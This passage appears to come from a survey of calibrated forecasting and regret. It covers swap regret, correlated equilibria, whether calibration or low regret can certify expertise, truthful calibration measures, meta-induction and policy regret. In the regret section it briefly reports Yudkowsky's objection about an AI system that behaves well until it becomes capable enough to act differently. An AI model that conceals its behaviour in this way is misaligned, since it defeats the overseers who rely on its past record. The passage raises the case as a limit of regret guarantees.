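A user with more actions adds up more errors, so the bound grows with the number of actions. Hu and Wu later removed this dependence for yes-or-no events.

Many users need forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the travel times on two roads, which makes calibration much harder. According to Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, when the number of possible outcomes, d + 1, is large, the best known guarantee is a total calibration error of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) over T rounds. With 11 outcomes and a million rounds, that is about 316,000, ignoring constants.

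When the forecaster predicts two quantities, Roth and Shi guarantee every user with k actions a swap regret of order kT^(5/8), but the forecaster's running time grows exponentially with T. Rivkin and colleagues improve the regret to order √(kT), up to logarithms, with a practical running time. For ten actions and a million rounds, this lowers the bound from about 56,000 to about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

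Their improvement uses the fact that, with two quantities, the forecasts that lead to a given action form a polygon. The k polygons split into a number of triangles proportional to k, so the forecaster only needs to keep its errors small on every triangle. Roth and Shi's method had to track convex shapes, and a grid has far more of those than triangles.

With more than two quantities, this approach works less well because the shapes become too complicated. Rivkin and colleagues instead list every way a user with k actions could divide up the possible forecasts. The regret stays proportional to √(kT) and to the number of quantities, ignoring logarithms, but the forecaster must know an upper limit on k and the calculation takes much longer.

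They also give evidence that some dependence on k can't be avoided when there are several quantities to forecast. They construct a user with about T actions whose swap regret is low only if the calibration error is low. A good guarantee that didn't depend on k would therefore solve a long-standing open problem about calibration.

### Calibrated players and correlated equilibrium

The oldest result about acting on calibrated forecasts comes from game theory. In 1997, Foster and Vohra studied players who repeatedly forecast each other's moves and choose the best reply to those forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, the long-run frequencies of the players' joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

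Two drivers meeting at a crossing are an example. A driver gets 1 for going while the other waits and 0 for waiting, and if both go, they crash and each loses 10. Suppose a traffic light shows one driver green and the other red, and each gets green half of the time. A driver who sees green does best to go because the other will wait, and a driver who sees red does best to wait because the other will go. Neither can gain by disobeying the light, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver earns ½ on average. Without the light, if the drivers chose at random and independently, the only equilibrium would have each one going with probability 1/11 and earning 0 on average.

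In general, a set of joint frequencies is a correlated equilibrium if no player could gain by consistently replacing one of their moves with another. This is the same as no player having swap regret, which calibrated forecasts guarantee. The forecasts therefore coordinate the players as the traffic light does, without anyone designing a signal. A player with only low external regret may still gain from such a replacement.

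Players can reach this result without forecasting. Hart (2020), in *Calibrated Forecasts, Regret Matching, Dynamics and Equilibria*, describes a procedure that he and Andreu Mas-Colell developed in 1996. After each round, a player calculates how much they would have gained by playing some other move every time they played their latest move, and switches to that other move with probability proportional to the gain. If everyone does this, the frequencies again approach the set of correlated equilibria.

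The result concerns averages over time, so play in individual rounds may never settle down. Continuously calibrated forecasts, by contrast, keep play close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round.

### Calibration and regret as two ways to bet

Foster and Hart connect calibration to regret through the people who use the forecasts. Derr and Williamson's *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity* (2024) instead uses a gambler who, as in defensive forecasting, tries to discredit the forecaster by winning bets. In each round, the gambler may choose any bet that would not make money on average if the forecast were correct.

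There are two natural ways to bet when the forecast is p and the outcome is y:

- **A calibration bet** pays α(y − p), where α is a stake of either sign. With α = 1 on a chosen group of rounds and 0 elsewhere, the gambler's capital is the number of events in the group minus the number that the forecasts implied.
- **A regret bet** pays β[(y − p)² − (y − e)²], where e is the forecast of a rival expert and β is a positive weight. With β = 1 in every round, the capital is the forecaster's regret against the expert.

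A calibration bet can always do at least as well as a regret bet. With α = 2β(e − p), it pays β(e − p)² more, whatever the outcome. In the other direction, a regret bet can come as close as the gambler likes to a calibration bet, if the rival's forecast is very close to p and the weight is large. For p = 0.4:

| Bet | Payoff if the event happens | Payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, α = 1 | 0.600 | −0.400 |
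| Regret, e = 0.5, β = 5 | 0.550 | −0.450 |
| Regret, e = 0.41, β = 50 | 0.595 | −0.405 |

Derr and Williamson prove that whatever a gambler can show about a forecaster with calibration bets, they can also show, approximately, with regret bets, and vice versa. The result holds well beyond yes-or-no events and squared loss. It follows because every permitted bet is, up to an arbitrarily small error, no better than some calibration bet and also no better than some regret bet.

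The equivalence concerns which bets are available, not how much regret corresponds to a given calibration error. Suppose the forecaster says 0.4 in 1,000 rounds and the event happens in 500 of them. The calibration bettor gains 100. The expert who says 0.41 has a total squared loss only 1.9 lower than the forecaster's, so the regret bettor has to multiply that difference by 50 to gain 95. Without that weight, a regret of 1.9 would look negligible.

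Derr and Williamson also have no general method for turning a calibration bettor's stakes into a regret bettor's experts and weights, or the reverse. If the forecaster states something other than a probability, such as a median, the equivalence requires both a loss function that is smallest on average when the forecast is true and a measure of error that averages zero only when the forecast is true. For a probability, squared loss and the difference y − p, respectively, meet these conditions. If only one of the two exists for a quantity, the type of bet based on it has no counterpart.

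The regret bettor may pick a new expert and a new weight in every round, whereas ordinary regret guarantees fix the experts in advance and weight every round equally. That is why the running average could have low regret against constants even though it was badly calibrated after the late change in the weather.

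## Whether calibration can identify a knowledgeable forecaster

A gambler who bets against a forecaster is testing whether the forecaster's probabilities fit the outcomes. It is tempting to conclude that a forecaster who survives such a test must know something about the events. For calibration, a short argument blocks this conclusion:

1. Someone who knows the true probabilities and states them will almost certainly pass a calibration test that runs long enough.
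2. Someone who knows nothing about the events can also be almost certain of passing, as Foster and Vohra proved.
3. A pass is therefore about as likely from an ignorant forecaster as from an expert, so it is no evidence of knowledge.

The first premise holds only if the test's tolerance is sensible. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, point out that an honest forecast of 80% on the first day fails a test with a tolerance of 0.1 whether or not the event happens, because it misses by either 0.2 or 0.8. The tolerance has to start wide and shrink slowly. With a suitable schedule, an honest forecaster fails on only finitely many days.

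A calibration test can't expose an ignorant forecaster who uses the hedging procedure, but it can expose forecasters who aren't trying to pass, such as the pundits studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Foster and Vohra quote. Tetlock collected pundits' ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

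### Checking rules

One response is to make the test harder by also checking calibration on subsets of the rounds. Suppose the outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, and the forecaster always says 50%. The forecaster is calibrated overall, and also on the odd rounds and the even rounds taken separately. But on the rounds that follow two 0s, the forecast is 50% and the outcome is always 1.

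Checking rules like those in Dawid's 1982 theorem can pick out such rounds. Some rules look only at past outcomes, and others also look at the forecast, for example by selecting days after rain when the forecast was between 0.4 and 0.5. In 2001 Ehud Lehrer showed how to stay calibrated under many rules of the first kind at once, without randomising. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra added rules of the second kind. Their forecaster must randomise, because Dawid's adversary defeats any deterministic one, but it satisfies any countable list of rules on every sequence. All possible computer programs fit on such a list because each is a finite text, so an ignorant forecaster can satisfy every check that a computer could carry out.

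Vovk and Shafer explain how one forecaster can handle infinitely many checks. Each check corresponds to a betting strategy, and Skeptic, the gambler in defensive forecasting, can give half of the starting capital to the first strategy, a quarter to the second, and so on. If any strategy's capital grows without limit, so does the total, so the forecaster only has to keep the total bounded. But the twentieth strategy starts with about a millionth of the capital and must multiply it a million-fold before the total shows a clear gain. The forecaster may therefore fail a check far down the list for a very long time.

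Vovk and Shafer suggest calling such forecasts descriptions of the past, which is similar to Hart's term "back-casting". Foster and Vohra contrast this with a stronger property called merging, in which the forecasts will agree with future outcomes. Merging requires calibration under all of the uncountably many checking rules, and the ignorant forecaster's guarantee doesn't cover them all.

### Sandroni's theorem

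Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that replacing calibration with a cleverer statistic doesn't help the tester. His theorem covers every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of rounds, using the forecasts and the outcomes. If a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes such a test with probability at least 95%, whatever those probabilities are, then some randomised forecaster who knows nothing also passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence of outcomes.

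Suppose a test lasts a single round and may fail honest forecasters at most 5% of the time. It can then fail a forecaster after rain only if the forecast chance of rain was at most 5%, and after a dry day only if it was at least 95%. Anyone can therefore pass by saying 50%, even without knowing anything about the weather.

With ten rounds, saying 50% every time no longer guarantees a pass. It gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences the same probability, and the test can fail the forecaster on as many as 51 of them, such as ten rainy days in a row. The ignorant forecaster needs a lottery over whole forecasting plans. The proof that a suitable lottery exists works like Hart's minimax proof, except that the forecaster's goal is to pass the test. If nature picks its sequence at random, a forecaster who knew the distribution could state the true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time.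 By a minimax theorem, some lottery over plans does equally well without that knowledge.

The theorem depends on requiring the test to pass the truth for every possible distribution, so an expert could know any lottery nature might use. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, as Foster and Vohra note, because a random mixture of good tests is also a good test. The proof gives no practical method of passing, but the hedging procedure gives one for calibration.

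### Tests that examine the whole forecasting method

Sandroni's test uses only the forecasts actually made. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg instead ask the forecaster to submit a probability distribution over all infinite sequences before the first round, which determines a forecast after every possible history, including those that never happen. Their test assigns to each distribution a meagre set of sequences, negligible in Belot's topological sense, that has probability one under that distribution. The forecaster passes if the actual sequence is in the set, so someone who submits the true distribution passes with probability one.

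An ignorant forecaster might still pass by choosing a distribution at random. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) prevents this with a Lusin set, an uncountable set of sequences that shares at most countably many members with any meagre set. The test removes every member of the Lusin set from the forecaster's meagre passing set, unless the forecaster gave that exact sequence positive probability. This does not lower an expert's chance of passing, because the test removes only countably many sequences, each of probability zero. But any lottery over distributions gives positive probability to at most countably many sequences, so the ignorant forecaster fails with probability one on every other member of the Lusin set.

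Nobody could run this test. Dekel and Feinberg's proof that a Lusin set exists relies on the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later found a test that doesn't need this assumption. Some versions can reject a forecaster after finitely many rounds, but Foster and Vohra warn that the number of rounds can be enormous and depends on the forecaster.

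Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that decides whether to reject in a given round using only the outcomes so far and the forecasts for rounds up to then, including forecasts for histories that didn't occur. A test that resists manipulation must therefore be able to reject a weather forecaster today because of what they would forecast next year.

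*Many Inspections Are Manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the impossibility to tests that use the entire infinite record, but only the forecasts actually made, provided the tests are Borel. This class includes every test built in countably many steps from conditions on finite stretches of the record. If such a test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. Shmaya uses the axiom of choice to construct a test outside this class that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. In some versions of set theory without that axiom, every test that is based only on the forecasts made and passes the informed forecaster can be manipulated. He also finds a more concrete exception when the expert repeatedly forecasts a single event that only the whole infinite sequence determines.

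### Limits on computation

Sandroni's ignorant forecaster may need unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, ask what happens without it.

For any deterministic forecaster with a limited running time, the tester can work out a sequence on which the forecaster never gives the actual outcome more than a 50% chance, much as Dawid's adversary does. The test passes everyone unless this sequence occurs, and then fails those who gave it a tiny probability. After 20 rounds, the forecaster has given the sequence a probability of at most one in a million and fails. An expert who knows the true probabilities is very unlikely to fail, because if the expert gives the sequence a tiny probability, it is very unlikely to occur. The test simulates the forecaster's calculations, so it needs only somewhat more computing time than the forecaster.

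Their factoring test is harder to pass without knowledge. It treats the outcomes as a number followed by a list of possible factors. A forecaster fails only if the list is the correct factorisation and the probability they gave to those factors, once the number was known, was below 1%. Honest experts rarely fail, because if the true probability of the correct factors is below 1%, they appear less than 1% of the time.

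An ignorant forecaster who can pass the test on every sequence must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least 1%. Anyone could then factor a large number by drawing candidate factors from these forecasts and multiplying them to check, which would succeed within about 100 attempts on average. Many encryption systems depend on the assumption that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. Fortnow and Vohra also describe a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving PSPACE-hard problems, which computer scientists believe are much harder than factoring.

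These tests show that it can be computationally infeasible for an ignorant forecaster to pass a test, even one that is quick to run. But the factoring test catches an ignorant forecaster only if nature produces factorisations, so it would pass almost anyone forecasting the weather. Ordinary calibration is still easy to pass without knowledge, because the hedging procedure needs only two counts for each forecast value.

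### Restrictions on what nature can do

Sandroni's theorem also fails if the tester can rule out some distributions in advance. Suppose everyone knows that the outcomes are tosses of one coin with a fixed chance of a 1. A forecaster announces a value for this chance before the first toss and passes if the frequency of 1s in 1,000 tosses is within 5 percentage points of it. A forecaster who knows the chance passes more than 99% of the time. One who doesn't has to guess, and if the chance could be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, any method of guessing passes at most about a fifth of the time for at least one of these values.

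The minimax proof breaks down because a lottery over coins isn't a coin with a fixed chance. A forecaster who knew only the lottery would start at 50% and adjust as the tosses came in, but the test doesn't allow such forecasts. Foster and Vohra describe a more general test by Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues, which assumes that nature's distribution can be learned from data and that the learning eventually ends. The expert must name a date by which they can make sharp predictions about future frequencies. Ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing this test.

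The drawback is that the test relies on prior knowledge about nature. If the coin's chance of heads drifts over time, the test may reject an expert who describes the drift perfectly. The next section covers tests that compare several forecasters, which also get around the theorem.

### Dawid's uniqueness theorem

Passing many checks constrains a forecaster more than the manipulation theorems suggest. Dawid proved in 1985 that any two sequences of forecasts that stay calibrated under all computable checking rules must agree in the long run.

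Suppose each day's weather is the same as the previous day's with probability 80%. One forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry day, and another always says 50%. Both are calibrated overall, but on the days after rain only the first forecaster's 80% matches the long-run frequency of rain. More generally, a rule can select the days on which the first forecast exceeds the second by more than 0.1. If both forecasters are calibrated on the selected days, there can be only finitely many of them, because otherwise the two average forecasts would stay at least 0.1 apart and couldn't both approach the observed frequency. Both forecasts must be computable, since the rule has to work them out before the outcome.

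Dawid concluded that the agreed values could count as objectively correct probabilities for that sequence. These probabilities depend on the information the forecasters use, so someone who also has satellite images may settle on different values.

This is consistent with the result that an ignorant forecaster can satisfy every computable checking rule. Suppose the weather follows a computable probability law that an expert knows, and an ignorant forecaster uses the method of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra. If there were infinitely many days on which the expert said about 80% and the ignorant forecaster said about 50%, both would have to match the frequency of the outcomes on those days. That is impossible, so such days eventually stop. The forecaster who started out ignorant ends up stating nearly the right probabilities. Vovk and Shafer make the same point about any law specified before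 the observations begin. If the outcomes never refute it, another forecaster can avoid refutation only by agreeing with it in the limit.

A perfect record under all these rules would therefore be useful, even from someone who began with no knowledge. But the theorem gives no date by which the forecasts must agree, and a real test applies only a few rules over a limited time. In this weather, a forecaster who always says 50% passes the plain calibration test however long it runs.

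### What calibration offers without certifying expertise

Foster and Hart respond to the manipulation results by arguing that calibrated forecasts are useful because they keep regret low for everyone who acts on them, whether the forecaster understands the weather or only balances past errors. But this benefit is limited, since calibration alone doesn't require the forecaster to tell rainy days from dry ones.

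Foster and Vohra think that tests should also focus on payoffs rather than on the forecasts themselves. Jain and Perchet describe work by several economists who designed tests for a particular decision. These tests pass experts, and they pass an uninformed forecaster only if acting on the forecasts does little harm.

### Whether calibration measures reward honesty

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities may have a reason not to state them. Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), criticised calibration on this ground. Suppose a forecaster has said 70% on ten days and it rained on eight of them, one more than the forecasts implied. The forecaster now believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 10%. These are the expected calibration errors:

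| Forecast for tomorrow | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.18 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

Lying reduces the expected error by about two thirds, so calibration isn't a proper way to reward forecasters in the short run. Seidenfeld argued that it adds nothing to coherence in the long run, because a coherent forecaster is already certain of being calibrated.

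Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, examined how far this problem extends. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the probability of each outcome gets the lowest expected penalty, at least approximately, by stating it. They compared the honest forecaster's penalty with the lowest penalty available, using the sequence of outcomes that makes the gap large:

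| Measure | Lowest penalty | Honest forecaster's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | order T |
| Smooth calibration error, calibration distance | 0 | order √T |
| U-calibration error | constant | order √T |

Covering up chance errors is enough to create a gap between honest and dishonest forecasters, as in the earlier example of coin tosses followed by certain outcomes. The trick also works when each group of three rounds has a fair coin toss, a certain 0 and a certain 1. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and has a calibration error of about 40 after 10,000 groups. A dishonest forecaster says 50% for the toss, 50% again for the certain outcome opposite to the toss's result, and the truth for the remaining round. The two errors at 50% cancel in every group, so the total error is zero.

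The gap can be much larger for calibration error, which is sensitive to small differences between forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) considers events whose true probabilities are evenly spaced. With 1,000 events and probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, an honest forecaster never repeats a forecast and has an expected calibration error of about 333. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an expected error of about 10.

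Proper scoring rules are perfectly truthful, but they don't measure calibration, since even the true probabilities have a large Brier score when the events are hard to predict. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore averaged the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the rounds, with each round having a 50% chance of inclusion. In the example with groups of three, an honest forecaster has one error of ½ in each group, with a random sign. The dishonest one has two errors of ½ with opposite signs, which add up to zero only when the subset includes both rounds or neither. The total error in a random subset has the same variance for both forecasters, so the dishonest one gains nothing. In general, honesty is optimal under this measure up to a constant factor.

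A truthful measure gives experts a reason to say what they know, but a low score doesn't prove that they know anything. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a deterministic forecaster with no knowledge can keep one such measure to order √T on every sequence.

Truthfulness also conflicts with protecting decision makers. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) proves that a measure can't be truthful if it limits every user's regret and also gives a low penalty to someone who says 50% for fair coins. To see why, suppose that over T days the true chance of rain stays extremely close to 50%, but each day it is slightly higher than on every earlier rainy day and slightly lower than on every earlier dry day. Every rainy day then has a lower chance of rain than every dry day. A user who follows the honest forecasts with a threshold between the two groups makes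 the wrong choice every day. Any measure that reflects this user's regret must give the honest forecaster a penalty of order T, while a forecaster who says 50% every day gets a penalty of only about √T.

This example depends on unrealistically precise probabilities. Qiao and Zhao show that the conflict largely disappears if a little random noise disturbs each true probability. They then obtain a measure that limits every user's regret and makes honest forecasting nearly optimal.

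Whether a calibration measure can be exactly truthful depends on when the forecaster learns the outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) achieves exact truthfulness when the forecaster makes all forecasts at once and so can't adjust later ones after bad luck. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* extends this to events with more than two outcomes. The expected error of its measure is the sum of a squared bias, which is smallest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, and a sampling variance term.

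Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that, when forecasts are made one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful if it also reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. Suppose ten fair coin tosses are followed by ten certain 1s. With probability 1/1,024, all the tosses give 0, and an honest forecaster has made ten forecasts of 50% without a single 1. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the last ten rounds would end up with ten 1s in twenty forecasts of 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated. Someone who lies only in this rare case scores the same as an honest forecaster in every other case, and so does better on average. This example assumes that the measure ignores the order of the rounds, but the full proof doesn't.

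The gain from lying can be tiny, though. Gokul and colleagues start with the average smooth calibration error per round, subtract an allowance for bad luck, and count anything below zero as zero. For a million rounds, the allowance could be about 0.03. An honest forecaster's error almost always stays within the allowance, which leaves no calibration penalty to reduce by lying. They then add a small multiple of the Brier score, which rewards honesty in every round. The ratio of an honest forecaster's expected penalty to the lowest possible expected penalty approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of rounds grows.

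### What an expert can gain while passing the test

The forecasters in these examples lie to improve their scores. Others may care more about what their audience does, like a financial analyst who earns a commission on every sale. Jain and Perchet study an expert who knows the true probabilities, wants to influence a decision maker, and must pass a calibration test to be believed.

When the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%, an honest expert forecasts 80% or 20%. An expert who forecasts 60% or 40% can also pass the calibration test by mixing the two kinds of day in the right proportions, but one who forecasts 100% or 0% fails. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, the patterns of forecasts that can pass are exactly those that come from blurring the honest ones in this way. An expert who passes may therefore be giving accurate forecasts that are less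 informative than the honest ones.

A forecaster can profit from blurring. Suppose an asset has an 80% chance of rising on half of the days and a 20% chance on the other half. An investor who buys it gains $2 if it rises and loses $3 if it doesn't, so buying is worthwhile when the chance of a rise is at least 60%. The forecaster is an analyst who earns a commission whenever the investor buys.

| Analyst's forecasts | Days with a purchase | Investor's average gain per day |
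|---|---|---|
| Honest: 80% on half of the days, 20% on the other half | 50% | $0.50 |
| Blurred: 60% on three quarters of the days, 20% on the rest | 75% | $0 |

The analyst says 60% on all the good days and on half of the bad ones. The asset rises on exactly 60% of those days, so the forecasts are calibrated. The investor, who breaks ties in the analyst's favour, buys more often and gains nothing from the analyst's knowledge. The calibration test can't detect this, and the investor has no regret, because neither buying every day nor never buying would have earned more.

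An analyst who doesn't know the probabilities can also pass the calibration test. If the process is stationary (its statistical pattern doesn't change over time), they can guarantee themselves roughly what an expert who reveals only the overall frequency would earn. Here that frequency is 50%, and the investor never buys at 50%, so the analyst earns no commission.

Replacing the calibration test with regret minimisation doesn't protect the investor either. Jain and Perchet show that an expert can always do as well against a decision maker who learns to minimise regret as against one who tests calibration, and in some cases strictly better.

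## Whether low regret can identify a knowledgeable forecaster

A calibration test uses only one forecaster's record, so it can't show that someone else could have forecast the same events far better. Regret measures that difference, so it is an obvious alternative for identifying knowledgeable forecasters.

### The case for regret

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defends guarantees of this kind in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He imagines betting on horse races after seeing other people's bets. Someone who knows nothing about horses can promise to do almost as well as the best of the other bettors, even if there are a billion of them, but can't promise to win money. If the loss on each race lies between 0 and 1, the exponential weights bound on regret falls to 0.05 per race after about 460 races with ten other bettors, and after about 4,100 with a billion.

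Critics of frequentist statistics, which doesn't use prior probabilities, often say it must assume a correct model of the data. Steinhardt replies that a regret guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but total loss will be low only if at least one of the available predictors is good. He finds this assumption more explicit than the Bayesian assumption that the data came from the prior, which he thinks rarely holds.

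Regret also has the same units as the loss. If the loss is money, regret is an amount of money, whereas a calibration error has to be translated into losses for each person who uses the forecasts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who favours Bayesian methods, replied that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation. For logarithmic loss there is one, since exponential weights then coincides with Bayesian updating. He also raised a harder objection, asking how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle an AI system that had always produced smiles by making people happy, until it became intelligent enough to behave differently. Regret bounds hold only if the loss in each round is limited to a fixed amount, so they offer no protection against a single disaster unlike anything in the record.

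### Following the best predictors as an answer to Hume

Philosophers have used the same guarantee to address the problem of induction, David Hume's question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Answering that this expectation has worked so far is circular, because that answer relies on the past pattern continuing.

In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction succeeds if any method does. His rule was to forecast the frequency observed so far. If the frequency settles down, the forecasts approach the same value, and if it doesn't, he argued, no method can succeed. But suppose it rains for one day, stays dry for two, rains for four, stays dry for eight, and so on. The frequency of rain never settles, yet anyone who spots the pattern can forecast every day correctly.

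The philosopher Gerhard Schurz repairs the argument by applying induction to prediction methods, which he calls meta-induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, presents it in two steps:

1. Someone who weights the available methods by their past success will do nearly as well as the best of them on every sequence. This is a regret bound, so it needs no assumption about nature.
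2. So far, scientific induction has predicted better than its rivals, such as astrology. It therefore has the most weight, and we are justified in following it.

Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks the meta-inductive argument may bring us closer to justifying induction than any earlier argument, but only if the finite-time regret bounds support it. A guarantee about only the infinite long run would justify nothing today, because a forecaster could say anything for the first million days, copy the best strategy afterwards and still satisfy the guarantee.

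Even with those bounds, the argument supports following science only for now. If astrologers began to predict better than scientists, the same procedure would soon favour the astrologers. Science also needs a very large lead. If it has 100 times the weight of each of 1,000 rivals, the rivals together still have ten times its weight, so if they agree with one another, the combined forecast will be close to theirs.

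Another difficulty is that people keep inventing new methods. In a follow-up paper subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a guarantee that still holds when the pool of methods grows.

Other critics focus on the claim about science's track record. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, argues that we must know which methods count as inductive before we can check their record. Many methods have also made exactly the same predictions as science so far but will diverge from it in the future, so meta-induction gives no reason to prefer science to any of them.

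How much low regret matters depends on which methods are in the pool. If the pool contained every possible continuation of the record with equal weight, half of the methods would predict rain tomorrow and half would predict a dry day. The same would be true on every later day, so the combined forecast would always be 50%. The regret bound would still hold, but with N = 2^T methods its ln N term would grow in proportion to T, so it would guarantee nothing useful. A useful bound requires leaving out most continuations, and choosing which ones to leave out brings back the assumption that some patterns are more plausible than others.

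Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, makes the related point that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, as many priors favour one as favour the other. A regret bound doesn't contradict this, since it guarantees only that the forecaster won't fall far behind the best method in the pool, not that it will beat any particular method on average.

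Henderson concludes in *Crossing Levels* that meta-induction has not yet solved the problem, because the step from methods to events relies on an approximation condition that she considers untenable. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz agrees that the condition is too strong but replies that a much weaker one is enough.

### A follower can match an expert

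Meta-induction uses other people's predictions, so someone can succeed at it without knowing anything about the events. Suppose the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%, and one of ten forecasters knows this. That forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 a day, or 160 over 1,000 days. Someone who knows nothing about weather but sees all ten forecasts each morning can combine them with Vovk's aggregating algorithm, whose regret is at most 1.15. This person's expected loss is therefore at most about 161, compared with 250 for always saying 50%.

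The expert and the follower have nearly the same score, so their scores can't show which of them is the expert. This doesn't matter to people who only want good forecasts, as long as the expert keeps publishing. If the expert retires, the follower is guaranteed only to match the other nine.

Low regret is even easier to achieve against poor rivals. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster may need to do very little to satisfy a poor measure. Suppose a forecaster must state a temperature each day such that the actual high stays below it 90% of the time. The forecaster can meet this target without knowing anything about the weather by saying 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and −1,000 on the tenth.

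Whether a forecaster beats a rival can also depend on the loss. Suppose an event happens on 99 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 99.9999% every day and forecaster B says 90%:

| Forecaster | Total squared loss | Total logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: 99.9999% | 1.00 | 13.8 |
| B: 90% | 1.80 | 12.7 |

A has negative regret against B under squared loss but positive regret under logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises A's near-certainty on the one day the event didn't happen. Both are proper scoring rules, so requiring a proper rule doesn't settle which forecaster is better.

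### Why a score means little on its own

Testers could do without rivals if a score had an absolute meaning. Under logarithmic loss, the lowest expected penalty for an event with probability p is its entropy,

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The lowest expected logarithmic loss a forecaster can achieve is 0.693 for a fair coin, 0.500 for an event with an 80% chance and 0.056 for one with a 99% chance. An average loss of 0.5 is the best possible when each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. If it rains exactly every other day, 0.5 is a poor score, since anyone who has noticed the pattern can reduce the loss to zero.

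A tester might pass forecasters whose average loss matches the entropy. Foster and Vohra point out that the tester would need to know the entropy in advance, which is the kind of knowledge about nature the test was supposed to avoid requiring. Setting the threshold at 0.693, the highest possible entropy of a yes-or-no event, doesn't help, because anybody can meet it by always forecasting 50%. With any lower threshold, an expert who correctly forecasts 50% for fair coin tosses would fail.

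The tester could instead calculate the entropy from the forecaster's own probabilities. If the forecast is p and the outcome is y, the loss exceeds that entropy by

(y − p) × ln((1 − p)/p).

This is the ordinary forecast error multiplied by a weight that depends only on the forecast, so the test is a form of calibration check. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by hedging over values that exclude 0 and 1. Forecasting 50% every time passes it exactly, because the weight at 50% is zero. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster.

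### When outcomes respond to forecasts

Comparing a forecaster with a rival can also mislead, because a regret calculation scores the rival's forecasts on the outcomes that actually occurred. This is reasonable against an oblivious adversary, but an adaptive one, such as the competing investors in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), might have responded differently to the rival's forecasts.

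Suppose an agency publishes a daily probability of a run on a weak bank. Depositors react to the previous day's forecast. If it was 50% or more, they panic, and a run happens with probability 90%. Otherwise, the probability of a run is 2%. Two agencies that never change their forecast can expect these results over 1,000 days, ignoring the first:

| Daily forecast | Days with a run | Squared loss | Loss of the other forecast on the same outcomes |
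|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 90 | 864 |
| 2% | 20 | 19.6 | 794 |

The agency that says 90% has no regret against any constant forecast. A rival who said 2% appears to have done badly, with a loss of 864, but only because the agency's warnings frightened the depositors. If the agency had said 2% every day, its loss would have been 19.6.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) propose measuring policy regret. This is the player's loss minus the loss the player would have suffered by following the alternative from the start, with the adversary responding to that alternative. Here, policy regret is 90 − 19.6 = 70.4. Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low standard regret by learning "how to make its competitors look bad".

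No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Suppose a player opens with a certain action with probability r. If the player opens with that action, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action in every later round. Otherwise, all losses are 0. The player's expected loss over T rounds is about rT, although always playing a different action would have led to no loss. The standard regret is still zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

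The player can do better if the adversary remembers only the last few rounds. The player can then repeat each action for a whole block of rounds and judge it by its average loss, since only the first few rounds of the block still reflect earlier actions. For example, an agency that said 2% for 100 days would see depositors calm down after the first day. With blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds, Arora and colleagues turn a standard regret of order √T into a policy regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds and a policy regret of order 10,000, compared with a standard regret of order 1,000.

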